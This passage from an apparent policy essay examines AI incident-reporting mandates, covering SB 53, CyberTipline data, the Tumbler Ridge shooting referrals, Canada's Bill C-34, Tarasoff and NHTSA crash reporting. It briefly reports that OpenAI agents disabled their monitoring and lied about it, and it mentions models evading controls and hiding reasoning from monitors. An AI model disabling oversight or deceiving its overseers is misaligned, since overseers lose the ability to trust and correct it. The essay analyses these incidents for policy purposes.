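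Other developers will notice that Bonta is using OpenAI's disclosures against it in the lawsuit. He cites the company's October admission that agents had disabled monitoring, and a later research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another company might reasonably advise against publishing similar admissions or findings.

A rough calculation shows when a lawsuit like this would discourage disclosure. Let $D$ be the legal cost of disclosing an incident, $H$ the larger cost if the company hides it and somebody finds out, and $q$ the chance of that happening. Leaving aside everything except legal costs, the company does better to disclose when

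$$q > \frac{D}{H}$$

Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company $5 million ($D$) and being caught hiding it costs $20 million ($H$). Disclosure then has the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If a lawsuit leads companies to expect another $10 million in costs whether they disclose an incident or are caught hiding it, the threshold rises to 15/30, or 50%. If they expect the extra $10 million only when caught hiding an incident, the threshold falls to 5/30, or about 17%. The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Punishing carelessness equally whether or not the company disclosed it makes hiding an incident relatively more attractive.

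It also gives companies a reason to be more careful, which could easily outweigh the loss of some blog posts. If OpenAI had followed up the warnings in May, there might have been no attack to disclose. The lost information would mainly concern incidents inside a company's own systems, where $q$ is low. Hugging Face was likely to notice a break-in on 41 of its servers, but nobody outside OpenAI would have known that an agent had switched off its monitoring and lied about it.

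The effect on reports to the state is less certain. Little public enforcement has involved SB 53 so far. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating (Fortune, 2026). If the November case ends in a settlement that gives OpenAI credit for what it disclosed, other companies may conclude that disclosure helps them. If OpenAI's own reports become the state's best evidence, those companies will probably send California only what the law clearly requires, which is currently very little.

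## Reporting duties without a duty to look

A company can report only the problems it knows about. If a law punishes companies for failing to report known problems but not for failing to look for them, a company may face the least legal risk when it knows very little.

Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, the law behind the CyberTipline, requires companies to report the abuse they know about but not to search for it. A storage service may therefore have to file a million reports a year if it checks every upload against a list of known abuse images, but almost none if it checks nothing.

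### Companies that search and companies that don't

NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) shows how widely the counts vary.

| Service | Reports in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 17,838,422 |
| Instagram | 11,430,007 |
| Google | 1,470,958 |
| WhatsApp | 1,389,618 |
| Omegle | 188,102 |
| Dropbox | 54,045 |
| Apple | 267 |

Omegle, a website that paired strangers for video chats, filed about 700 times as many reports as Apple, and Dropbox filed about 200 times as many. Dropbox is a better comparison for Apple than Facebook is, because Dropbox mainly stores files, and social networks spread images more widely than private storage does.

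Apple's count is low mostly because it searches so little. Google checks uploaded images against known abuse material. Apple announced a similar plan for iCloud photos in 2021 but dropped it after privacy experts objected. An Apple executive wrote that the company had "chosen to not know in enough places where we really cannot say" how much abuse material it carries, according to iDrop News' *West Virginia Sues Apple, Alleging iCloud is a ‘Safe Haven’ for CSAM*. The West Virginia Attorney General sued Apple in February 2026, calling its failure to use available detection tools "a choice". The suit relies on consumer protection law because section 2258A doesn't require companies to search.

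Apple may have had good reasons for its choice. Many customers want storage that nobody inspects, and a system that scans for abuse images could later scan for political material if a government demanded it. A company that files few reports therefore isn't necessarily trying to avoid them.

The effect of widening the reporting duty in May 2024 is hard to judge from report counts. According to NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*, trafficking reports rose about 260% from the first half of that year to the second, while enticement reports fell about 9%. NCMEC thinks companies may have started choosing report categories more accurately, so some of the extra trafficking reports could be cases they would previously have filed under another category.

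### What encryption did to the reports

End-to-end encryption prevents a company from reading its users' messages, so the company doesn't gain knowledge from them that it would have to report. An internal Meta briefing predicted that default encryption would reduce the company's reports to NCMEC by 65%, according to Platformer. Roya News' *Decision regarding Meta's Messenger sparks outrage* gives the forecast as a fall from 18.4 million reports a year to 6.4 million. In 2023, Meta staff warned of a smaller loss, about 7.5 million reports a year from Messenger, according to IBTimes UK.

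Facebook reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents in 2024, a fall of 39%. This was close to the smaller estimate, though Meta only finished encrypting Messenger that summer. Meta also stopped reporting some images that broke its rules but weren't illegal. Souras estimated that this removed at most 200,000 reports. Encryption is the most likely cause of the rest of the fall. Nobody knows how many children the police failed to find as a result.

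Encrypted services can still file many reports. WhatsApp, which is encrypted, filed nearly 1.4 million in 2023, according to Engadget. A company that can't read messages can still choose to check profile pictures and look at messages that users complain about.

Companies in the EU have twice lost their legal basis for scanning messages. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to cover messaging services, which left companies without clear permission to scan. Reports from EU services fell by 58% in 18 weeks, according to IWF's *EU failure on temporary derogation puts children at risk* (2026). The EU then passed a temporary exemption, which expired on April 3, 2026. This time Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. Germany's federal police kept receiving more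 than 10,000 tips a month, Meister reported in June in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026).

The number of reports therefore depended on whether companies scanned, and legal permission to scan mattered only when it changed what they did. The EU restored the exemption on July 31, but only until April 2028, according to the IWF. The exemption excludes encrypted messaging, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026).

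### Why Congress doesn't order companies to search

If Congress required companies to scan their users' files, the evidence they found might be unusable. A company that searches on government orders may count as an agent of the state, and its scans would then generally need a warrant, as a police search does.

The Supreme Court took this view of compulsion in Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), when it treated drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules as government searches. It upheld the tests as reasonable, but a court might not find it reasonable to scan everybody's private photographs. In United States v. Stevenson (2013), a federal appeals court held that a duty to report doesn't by itself make an internet company a government agent when the company chooses to scan. Defendants would have a much better argument that the company was a government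 agent if the law required the scan.

Lawsuits can push companies to look for harm without ordering any particular search. New Mexico won $942 million from Meta over harm to children, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). That is more than 900 times the highest fine for a single failure to report under section 2258A. During the trial, Meta said it would stop offering encrypted messages on Instagram, though it told CNN this was because few people used them (ABC 17 News). The case concerned Meta's safety claims and product design, so it punished the company for harm on its platforms whether or not Meta had known enough to file a report.

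The constitutional problem mostly disappears when an AI developer tests its own model, because no customer's private files are involved. Legislators can therefore require developers to look for dangerous capabilities, though they can't safely require companies to look for abuse images or search users' conversations.

### How a fine can discourage testing

A dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, may go unnoticed until somebody tests for it or uses it. Suppose a test costs $m$ and has a probability $b$ of finding a problem. Finding it early is worth $v$ to the developer, which can fix the model before anyone gets hurt. But once the developer knows, it must either report the problem or hide it and risk a fine. Let $k$ be the cost of the cheaper option. A developer that cares only about money runs the test when

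$$b\,(v-k) > m$$

Suppose a developer can run a test that costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a problem, and that learning of the problem early is worth $4 million. As in the earlier example of a company hiding an incident, reporting the problem costs $5.02 million in staff time and lost business. Hiding it carries a 20% chance of losing $5 million in business anyway and paying a $1 million fine, an expected cost of $1.2 million. Finding a problem and hiding it is therefore worth $4 million minus $1.2 million, or $2.8 million, and a 10% chance of that is worth $280,000. This is more than the test costs, so the developer runs it and hides any problem it finds.

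If the fine rises to $30 million, hiding the problem has an expected cost of $7 million, so reporting it is cheaper. But reporting costs $5.02 million, which is more than early knowledge is worth to the developer, so it doesn't run the test. The public is arguably worse off than under the lower fine, because a developer that hid the problem could still have fixed it.

The numbers are invented, and $v$ could be far larger for a capability that might kill people. But the example shows why a heavy fine for not reporting works badly on its own. A penalty for not testing would help, and so would confidential reporting, which lowers $k$.

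### What developers must assess

| Rule | Must developers test? | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Not clearly | Federal government |
| California's SB 53 | As their own frameworks provide | The public, and the state for internal use |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The EU's AI Office |
| US framework of June 2026 | No, it is voluntary | Federal government |

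President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of relevant safety tests. It mostly required companies to share what they found, and did little to stop them from testing less. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), then argued that states should require more openness, and California later passed SB 53.

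SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, each company also sends the state a confidential summary of "any assessments" of the risk from models it uses only internally. The word "any", in the text published by Counsel Stack, means that a company with no new assessment has little to send.

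The EU's AI Act goes further by directly requiring providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also write a report on each model and keep it up to date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't update one if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month.

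A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in *Lawfare*. Government testers could find capabilities that a developer had missed or preferred not to look for. But *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge how much testing has been done under it.

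### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, by Nolan and Forlini (2026), describes the allegation. In a framework published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give it a tier from one to three for each risk. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

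OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy that it calls the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that policy doesn't cover loss of control, a risk that OpenAI's own agents had just brought to wide attention.

The framework's wording gives OpenAI a partial defence. OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and the framework describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". But the framework also says that OpenAI reviews the tiers for every category before accepting a model's remaining risk, and publishes details of these assessments when the model launches. If OpenAI assigned tiers to Astra, it should explain why it didn't publish them. If it didn't assign any, it is hard to see how it followed its own procedure.

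Astra's safety report did contain some relevant evidence. OpenAI found the model significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls in realistic computer tasks. The trend is good, but a model can improve on its predecessor and still be dangerous, so a fixed scale would have been useful.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that companies choose their own rules under SB 53 and only have to follow them. This gives them a reason to write vague ones, because a developer that promises "appropriate" testing is much harder to catch breaking its promise than one that lists specific tests. When the Midas Project earlier accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the group had misread its Preparedness Framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune.

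### Do developers avoid looking?

Astra is also the best evidence against the idea that reporting duties stop developers from testing. OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability, rated it "critical", the highest level, and published the finding even though it delayed wider sales. OpenAI then limited the first release to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

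Developers have strong commercial reasons to run tests of hacking ability like these, because customers value a model that can find flaws in software. A frightening result can even work as advertising. Developers have much less commercial reason to test for deception or manipulation, since few customers will pay more for a model that can hide its reasoning from a monitor. If reporting duties discourage any testing, it is probably testing of this second kind. The missing loss-of-control tiers are consistent with that, but also with OpenAI's explanation that its methods for measuring those risks are immature.

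Outside testers could fill some of the gap, but the developer usually decides whether to let them in. In its framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for outside researchers who test models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

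Reporting duties probably haven't stopped the leading developers from testing for the best-known dangers, but they may subtly affect how hard the testers try. A team that gives a model a few simple prompts may honestly conclude that it can't do something, when a team with better tools and another month would have found that it can. Nobody has compared the amount or quality of testing before and after SB 53, and that would require records that only the companies have.

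### Can a capability finding be over-reported?

A flood of reports like the CyberTipline's is unlikely because there are so few AI developers, and their false alarms delay their own releases and lead them to add extra safeguards.

The findings could still become uninformative. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is sensible when choosing safeguards, but if developers rate every new model as dangerous for that reason, a regulator can't tell which ones are, much as the government learns nothing in Takáts's model when banks report every transfer. Developers can fix this by reporting whether their tests demonstrated the capability or only failed to rule it out.

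A useful finding also needs enough detail for others to judge it. A regulator learns very little from the statement "The model may assist with biological threats." The regulator would learn far more from a report that, for example, 40 novices with the model completed a defined laboratory task twice as often as 40 novices with only a search engine. The regulator would also need to know which model version the novices used, whether its safeguards were on, and who ran the test.

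A finding that a model is safe needs even more detail, because it may only reflect a weak test. OpenAI's framework treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A report should therefore state how much time and computing power the testers had, what tools they gave the model, and whether the model seemed to detect that it was being tested.

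## Reporting dangerous users to the police

An AI company that reports a violent user accuses someone else on incomplete evidence, as a teacher does when reporting a parent. Canadian and US federal law let companies tell the police about a user in an emergency but don't require it, so each company sets its own threshold for reporting. A mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 led many people to ask whether the law should set that threshold.

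### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the messages. Some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police, according to *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante). But OpenAI's policy required signs of "credible and imminent planning", and the company decided the messages fell short. It banned the account but did not tell the police.

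On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people, six of them children, in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting. It also discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI's vice president of global policy disclosed this in a letter to Canadian ministers that month (O'Leary, 2026).

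The police already knew a good deal about the shooter. According to Diab's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, officers had made several mental-health calls to her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, but their lawful owner, who was not the shooter, petitioned to get them back.

Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, suggests that the real failure may have been in mental-health care and crisis services. The same facts can also support reporting, because an officer who knew about the hospital stays and the guns could have judged the messages much better than OpenAI could. Child protection agencies similarly combine what a teacher and a neighbour have each noticed.

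Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. It would have reached the police at least seven months before the attack. They had already intervened several times, and the messages might not have given them grounds to do more.

The long gap also shows a problem with requiring companies to report only "imminent" threats. OpenAI may well have been right in June 2025 that no attack was imminent. But this threshold excludes people who are slowly becoming dangerous, even though police and doctors would have the most time to help in those cases.

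### OpenAI's new threshold

OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months" before the February letter, with advice from mental-health and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 to the police.

This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI reached that conclusion knowing what the user had gone on to do. If the company changed its criteria several months before the letter, it probably did so before the shooting, yet it evidently hadn't reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. In early March its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured the Canadian government that it would review past cases, according to Diab.

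OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company now handles these cases. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, they pass it on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so it kept the word "imminent" when it changed its policy.

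Human review should make these referrals far more precise than Amazon's automated reports to the CyberTipline, but it can be slow, and a warning may be useless by the time somebody reads it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

### What 200 referrals show

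On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 police referrals from July to September. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria raised the number. The table compares the number of referrals with two of the company's other figures. The user count comes from OpenAI's recap of its September developer conference.

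| OpenAI's figures for 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users, September | 1.2 billion |
| Reports to the CyberTipline, January to June | 126,597, or about 63,000 a quarter |
| Police referrals, July to September | over 200 |

OpenAI therefore made about one referral for every six million weekly users, and one for every 300 or so CyberTipline reports. The gap between the two kinds of report is unsurprising, because software can match known abuse images, but a referral requires somebody to predict what a person will do.

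The total would grow quickly under a lower threshold. If OpenAI reported one weekly user in 100,000, police forces around the world would receive 12,000 reports a week.

The small number of referrals suggests that OpenAI is selective, but it doesn't show what share of them were warranted, because OpenAI hasn't said how many led to an arrest, a charge or medical help. It also hasn't said which countries' police received them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders can't check the number of referrals.

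Even a full list of outcomes would leave some doubt. If officers visit a man who has threatened his colleagues and he never attacks anyone, the visit may have stopped him, or he may never have intended to attack. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, as it is for child abuse.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The man left custody on August 13, after 54 days, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

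Judging by his release date, the police must have arrested him around June 20, so OpenAI made that referral before the quarter in which it counted 200 referrals.

The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show whether the conversation was a fantasy, or whether the chatbot encouraged him. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the police received a third-party report that left out material that might have embarrassed OpenAI.

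OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to publishing the outcomes of referrals.

### What Canada's bill would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the bill's crisis rules as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. However, the bill wouldn't require companies to report dangerous users to the police. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. The same rule would apply to users who talked about suicide or self-harm.

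The bill mainly requires companies to disclose how they handle police referrals. Each company would publish a safety plan describing any protocols for alerting the police to serious risks, with data on how often it did so, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. A new Digital Safety Commission could also issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*. Such guidance might make companies' thresholds more similar without creating a penalty for failing to report a user.

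The commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, on companies that broke the act's other rules. Courts could impose up to C$20 million or 5% for the most serious offences. A company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

The bill wouldn't require companies to search for harmful content, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. Critics reply that a chatbot can't interrupt dangerous conversations unless software checks all of them. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that these checks will discourage legitimate conversations about history, politics and literature. The critics are right that software would have to check every conversation. But a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it, and an automatic interruption is much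 less intrusive than an employee reading the conversation or a police officer visiting the user.

The interruption might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI took the more drastic step of banning the shooter's account, and she opened another. A crisis line may help many distressed people who would never hurt anyone, but a person who is threatening violence can refuse its help.

After debate in October, the bill went to the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee in late November. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts changes to the bill. Much of the detail would come later in regulations, so the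 act could take years to have its full effect.

### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia announced on September 21, 2026, that it had sued OpenAI in California. The province accuses the company of failing to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity (Blake, 2026, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Role in Deadly Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). That history is the best evidence of whether OpenAI's reviewers made a reasonable decision.

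Witnesses to the shooting had filed 30 lawsuits of their own earlier that month. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

The province also wants new federal law. Sharma said the case showed an "urgent need for strong national safeguards" (Omid, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*, 2026). Days later she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

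If the province wins, companies may act as though they had a duty to report, even if no legislature creates one. They could owe large damages for not reporting a user who later killed someone, which would encourage defensive reporting much as a heavy fine does. A statute can at least define in advance when a company must report, whereas a jury would decide whether the warning signs had been clear enough after a killing, when hindsight makes them look clearer.

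### Should the law require referrals?

Giansante, writing in a personal capacity for a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that AI companies shouldn't set their own reporting thresholds when banks and health professionals can't. A company that faces no consequences for a wrong decision will tend to do nothing. OpenAI's record gives this argument some support. The company changed its reporting criteria privately, and a Canadian minister had to summon its executives to find out how the criteria worked.

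The comparison with banks is weaker than it looks, because banks' reports are useful largely as records that investigators can search later, while a report of a planned shooting is meant to get police to act before it happens.

Van Dort, a law student at the University of Minnesota, proposes a US tipline for serious threats, similar to the CyberTipline. Companies would send it the threats their software flagged, and a body of experts would decide which to pass to the police. The European Union's Digital Services Act, another precedent, requires large online platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life.

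Expert screening is a good idea, but the experts would need the conversations, because a threatening sentence without the rest of the conversation is even harder to judge than an image. Section 2258A lets companies decide whether to include the flagged communication and details of the user in CyberTipline reports, although Van Dort writes that both are required. A threat tipline copied from that law would have the same weakness.

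Diab objects that any screening body would still have only partial information. People use chatbots to get help with crime novels, play out violent games and vent about their bosses. Threat assessors normally also consider a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and even with that information they find violence hard to predict.

That is a strong objection to letting companies make the final decision. It is weaker against an agency that could consult police records, because in the Tumbler Ridge case those records contained most of the information OpenAI lacked. But an agency that looked up the history of everyone who typed something violent would be very intrusive, and nearly all of those people would be harmless.

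Diab also points out that screening depends on companies scanning private conversations. OpenAI already scans them without any duty to report, but such a duty could discourage other companies from starting.

Geist warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that if chatbot companies must report suspicious messages, the same reasoning applies to email, texts and documents in cloud storage, which together cover almost everything people write. Low reporting thresholds could also bring the police to innocent people's homes, and Van Dort acknowledges that such visits can escalate into violence. Geist would require companies to publish their standards and yearly totals of disclosures to the police, an approach Bill C-34 largely follows. But the public can learn very little from a total without outcomes, such as OpenAI's figure of 200.

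The case for a duty depends heavily on its trigger, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows.

| Rule | Would OpenAI have had to tell the police in June 2025? |
|---|---|
| Existing Canadian law | No |
| Bill C-34 as introduced | No |
| A duty to report credible and imminent threats | No, by OpenAI's own assessment |
| A duty to report any reasonable suspicion | Probably, since some reviewers were worried |

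Van Dort concedes that a duty might not resolve cases like this one, in which the danger isn't clearly imminent. A narrow duty would probably not have changed what OpenAI did, unless a regulator or court had read the trigger more broadly than the company did. A duty broad enough to cover the case would also cover many people who are only venting anger or writing fiction. Supporters who cite Tumbler Ridge are arguing for the broad version, and they need to explain how the police would cope with the reports.

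### Therapists and the duty to protect

Psychotherapists have had a similar duty for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, decided that he was rational and let him go. Poddar stopped going to therapy and, about two months later, killed Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

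In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect an intended victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Reasonable care could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. California later narrowed therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states adopted their own versions, some requiring therapists to act and others only permitting it.

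The ruling rested on the special relationship between therapist and patient. British Columbia's lawsuit may test whether a company has a similar relationship with a user it has never met. Even if a company does, California's narrower rule wouldn't cover a user who didn't threaten anyone in particular.

The Tarasoff case also shows the risk of relying on the police. They received a report from a professional who had examined the man in person, and they still misjudged him. Their intervention seems to have ended the treatment that was his best chance of help.

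*Tarasoff, Myth and Reality*, a 1984 survey by Givelber, Bowers and Blitch, found that therapists often thought the ruling always required a warning, although the court had asked only for reasonable care. Many also believed they had an ethical obligation to protect victims whatever the law required. In *Where the Public Peril Begins*, a survey of California therapists published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1978, some therapists said that patients had become reluctant to talk about violence. Both surveys miss people who avoided therapy altogether, because therapists can describe only the patients they see.

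The economist Griffin Edwards studied the effect on violence itself in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States had adopted different rules at different times, so Edwards could compare how homicide rates changed in states with and without a mandatory duty, while accounting for lasting differences between states. Edwards estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5%, and suggested that some patients had forgone treatment that would have kept them from violence.

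An effect that large is hard to believe. In a country with 20,000 homicides a year, 5% is 1,000 deaths, and for the explanation to hold, confidential therapy would have had to prevent nearly all of them. Homicide rates also rose and fell sharply in the decades after Tarasoff, for reasons that affected some states earlier or more severely than others. If those changes happened to coincide with new duties, researchers comparing states could mistake their effects for the effects of the duties. Homicide rates also don't show whether any particular killer had avoided a therapist.

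The study is still useful evidence that a duty to warn could lead to deaths as well as prevent them, and it doesn't support the assumption that more warnings necessarily mean fewer killings.

### Would users stop confiding in chatbots?

In late 2025, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. About 0.15% of them, or about 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal intent in a given week, according to OpenAI figures that Platformer reported. Many of them might say less if they thought the police could read their chats.

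Nobody seems to have measured whether reporting to the police changes what users say. ChatGPT gained about 400 million weekly users in the year the Tumbler Ridge case made OpenAI's monitoring widely known, so the news evidently didn't drive people away in large numbers. But the total can't show how the few users who have violent thoughts responded. They could avoid that subject and keep using ChatGPT for other things, or run an open model on their own computers, where no company would see the conversation.

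Evidence from elsewhere suggests that some people would become more careful about what they say. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American government surveillance. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and these readers had little reason to expect the police to contact them. Someone thinking about hurting a colleague has much more reason to keep quiet. Some poor mothers likewise avoid public assistance because they fear being reported for child abuse.

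This silence could do less harm than it does in therapy. A patient who leaves a good therapist loses treatment, while nobody knows how often talking to a chatbot prevents violence, and some users might talk to a friend or a doctor instead. But the company would also lose the warning signs it was supposed to report to the police, and its count of referrals wouldn't show the loss.

OpenAI could look for the effect in its own records. It already estimates the share of users who express suicidal intent, and it could estimate the share who express violent intent in each week before and after the February news about its referral policy. A sudden fall in that share, with no similar fall in conversations about other sensitive subjects, would be good evidence that some users had stopped confiding.

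## Design choices that change what a mandate yields

A legislature that requires reports can do little about users who stop confiding in chatbots, but it has much more control over what triggers a report, what the report contains, who reads it and what happens to whoever sends it. Two American safety systems offer evidence on these choices. One collects confidential reports from pilots about their own mistakes, and the other requires carmakers to report crashes involving their vehicles.

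### Naming the events that count

A vague reporting trigger leads to both under-reporting and over-reporting, because companies that want to stay silent read it narrowly and nervous reporters read it broadly. According to Wei and Heim, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for those same problems.

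Precise wording can also create gaps. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In research by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Those states may have tightened other rules too, but the result suggests that a small change in a definition can matter a good deal.

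A list of reportable events needs a general clause for unforeseen cases, and someone has to keep the list up to date. For example, a list written in 2024 would probably not have mentioned agents leaving messages for one another.

### Carmakers reporting their own crashes

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, is the closest American precedent for the AI incident laws, because it requires about a hundred companies to report on their own technology. It covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems that need a human to watch the road, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

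The 2021 trigger left companies little to interpret. They had to report a crash if the system had been running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash involved at least one of the following:

- a death or an injury that needed hospital treatment
- an airbag going off
- a vehicle that needed towing
- a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user

The first report was due one day after the company learned of the crash, and an update on the tenth day. Companies also had to report less serious crashes of automated driving systems once a month. If they had nothing to report, they had to say so, which made it riskier to hide a crash. Nobody had to decide whether the software was to blame, a question each company had a strong reason to answer in its own favour.

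In the first ten months of data, which NHTSA published in June 2022, companies reported 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems and 130 with automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, partly because it had so many cars with these systems on the road and partly because its cars send crash data to the company wirelessly. Other carmakers often hear of a crash only when a customer complains. As with the CyberTipline, companies that can detect more incidents report more of them.

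Many of the reports were of little use. Nobody was hurt in 108 of the 130 automated driving crashes, and some involved another driver running into a slow or stationary car. A car's manufacturer and its operator sometimes both had to report the same crash, so there were more reports than crashes. The order also didn't collect mileage, so the reports alone couldn't show whose cars crashed more often per mile.

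In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise filed both of the order's required reports on time but left out the dragging. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and a further $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, which probably cost the company far more. The order's clear trigger got Cruise to file, but only outside evidence, including video of the crash, exposed the omission.

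NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and the monthly reports cover only crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage. Towing alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable. The $1,000 minimum should remove many reports of minor damage, such as scratched bumpers, while losing little useful information. The towing change is harder to defend, since a crash that wrecks a car without hurting anyone is often a near miss. It also makes later totals hard to compare with earlier ones.

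### What a useful report contains

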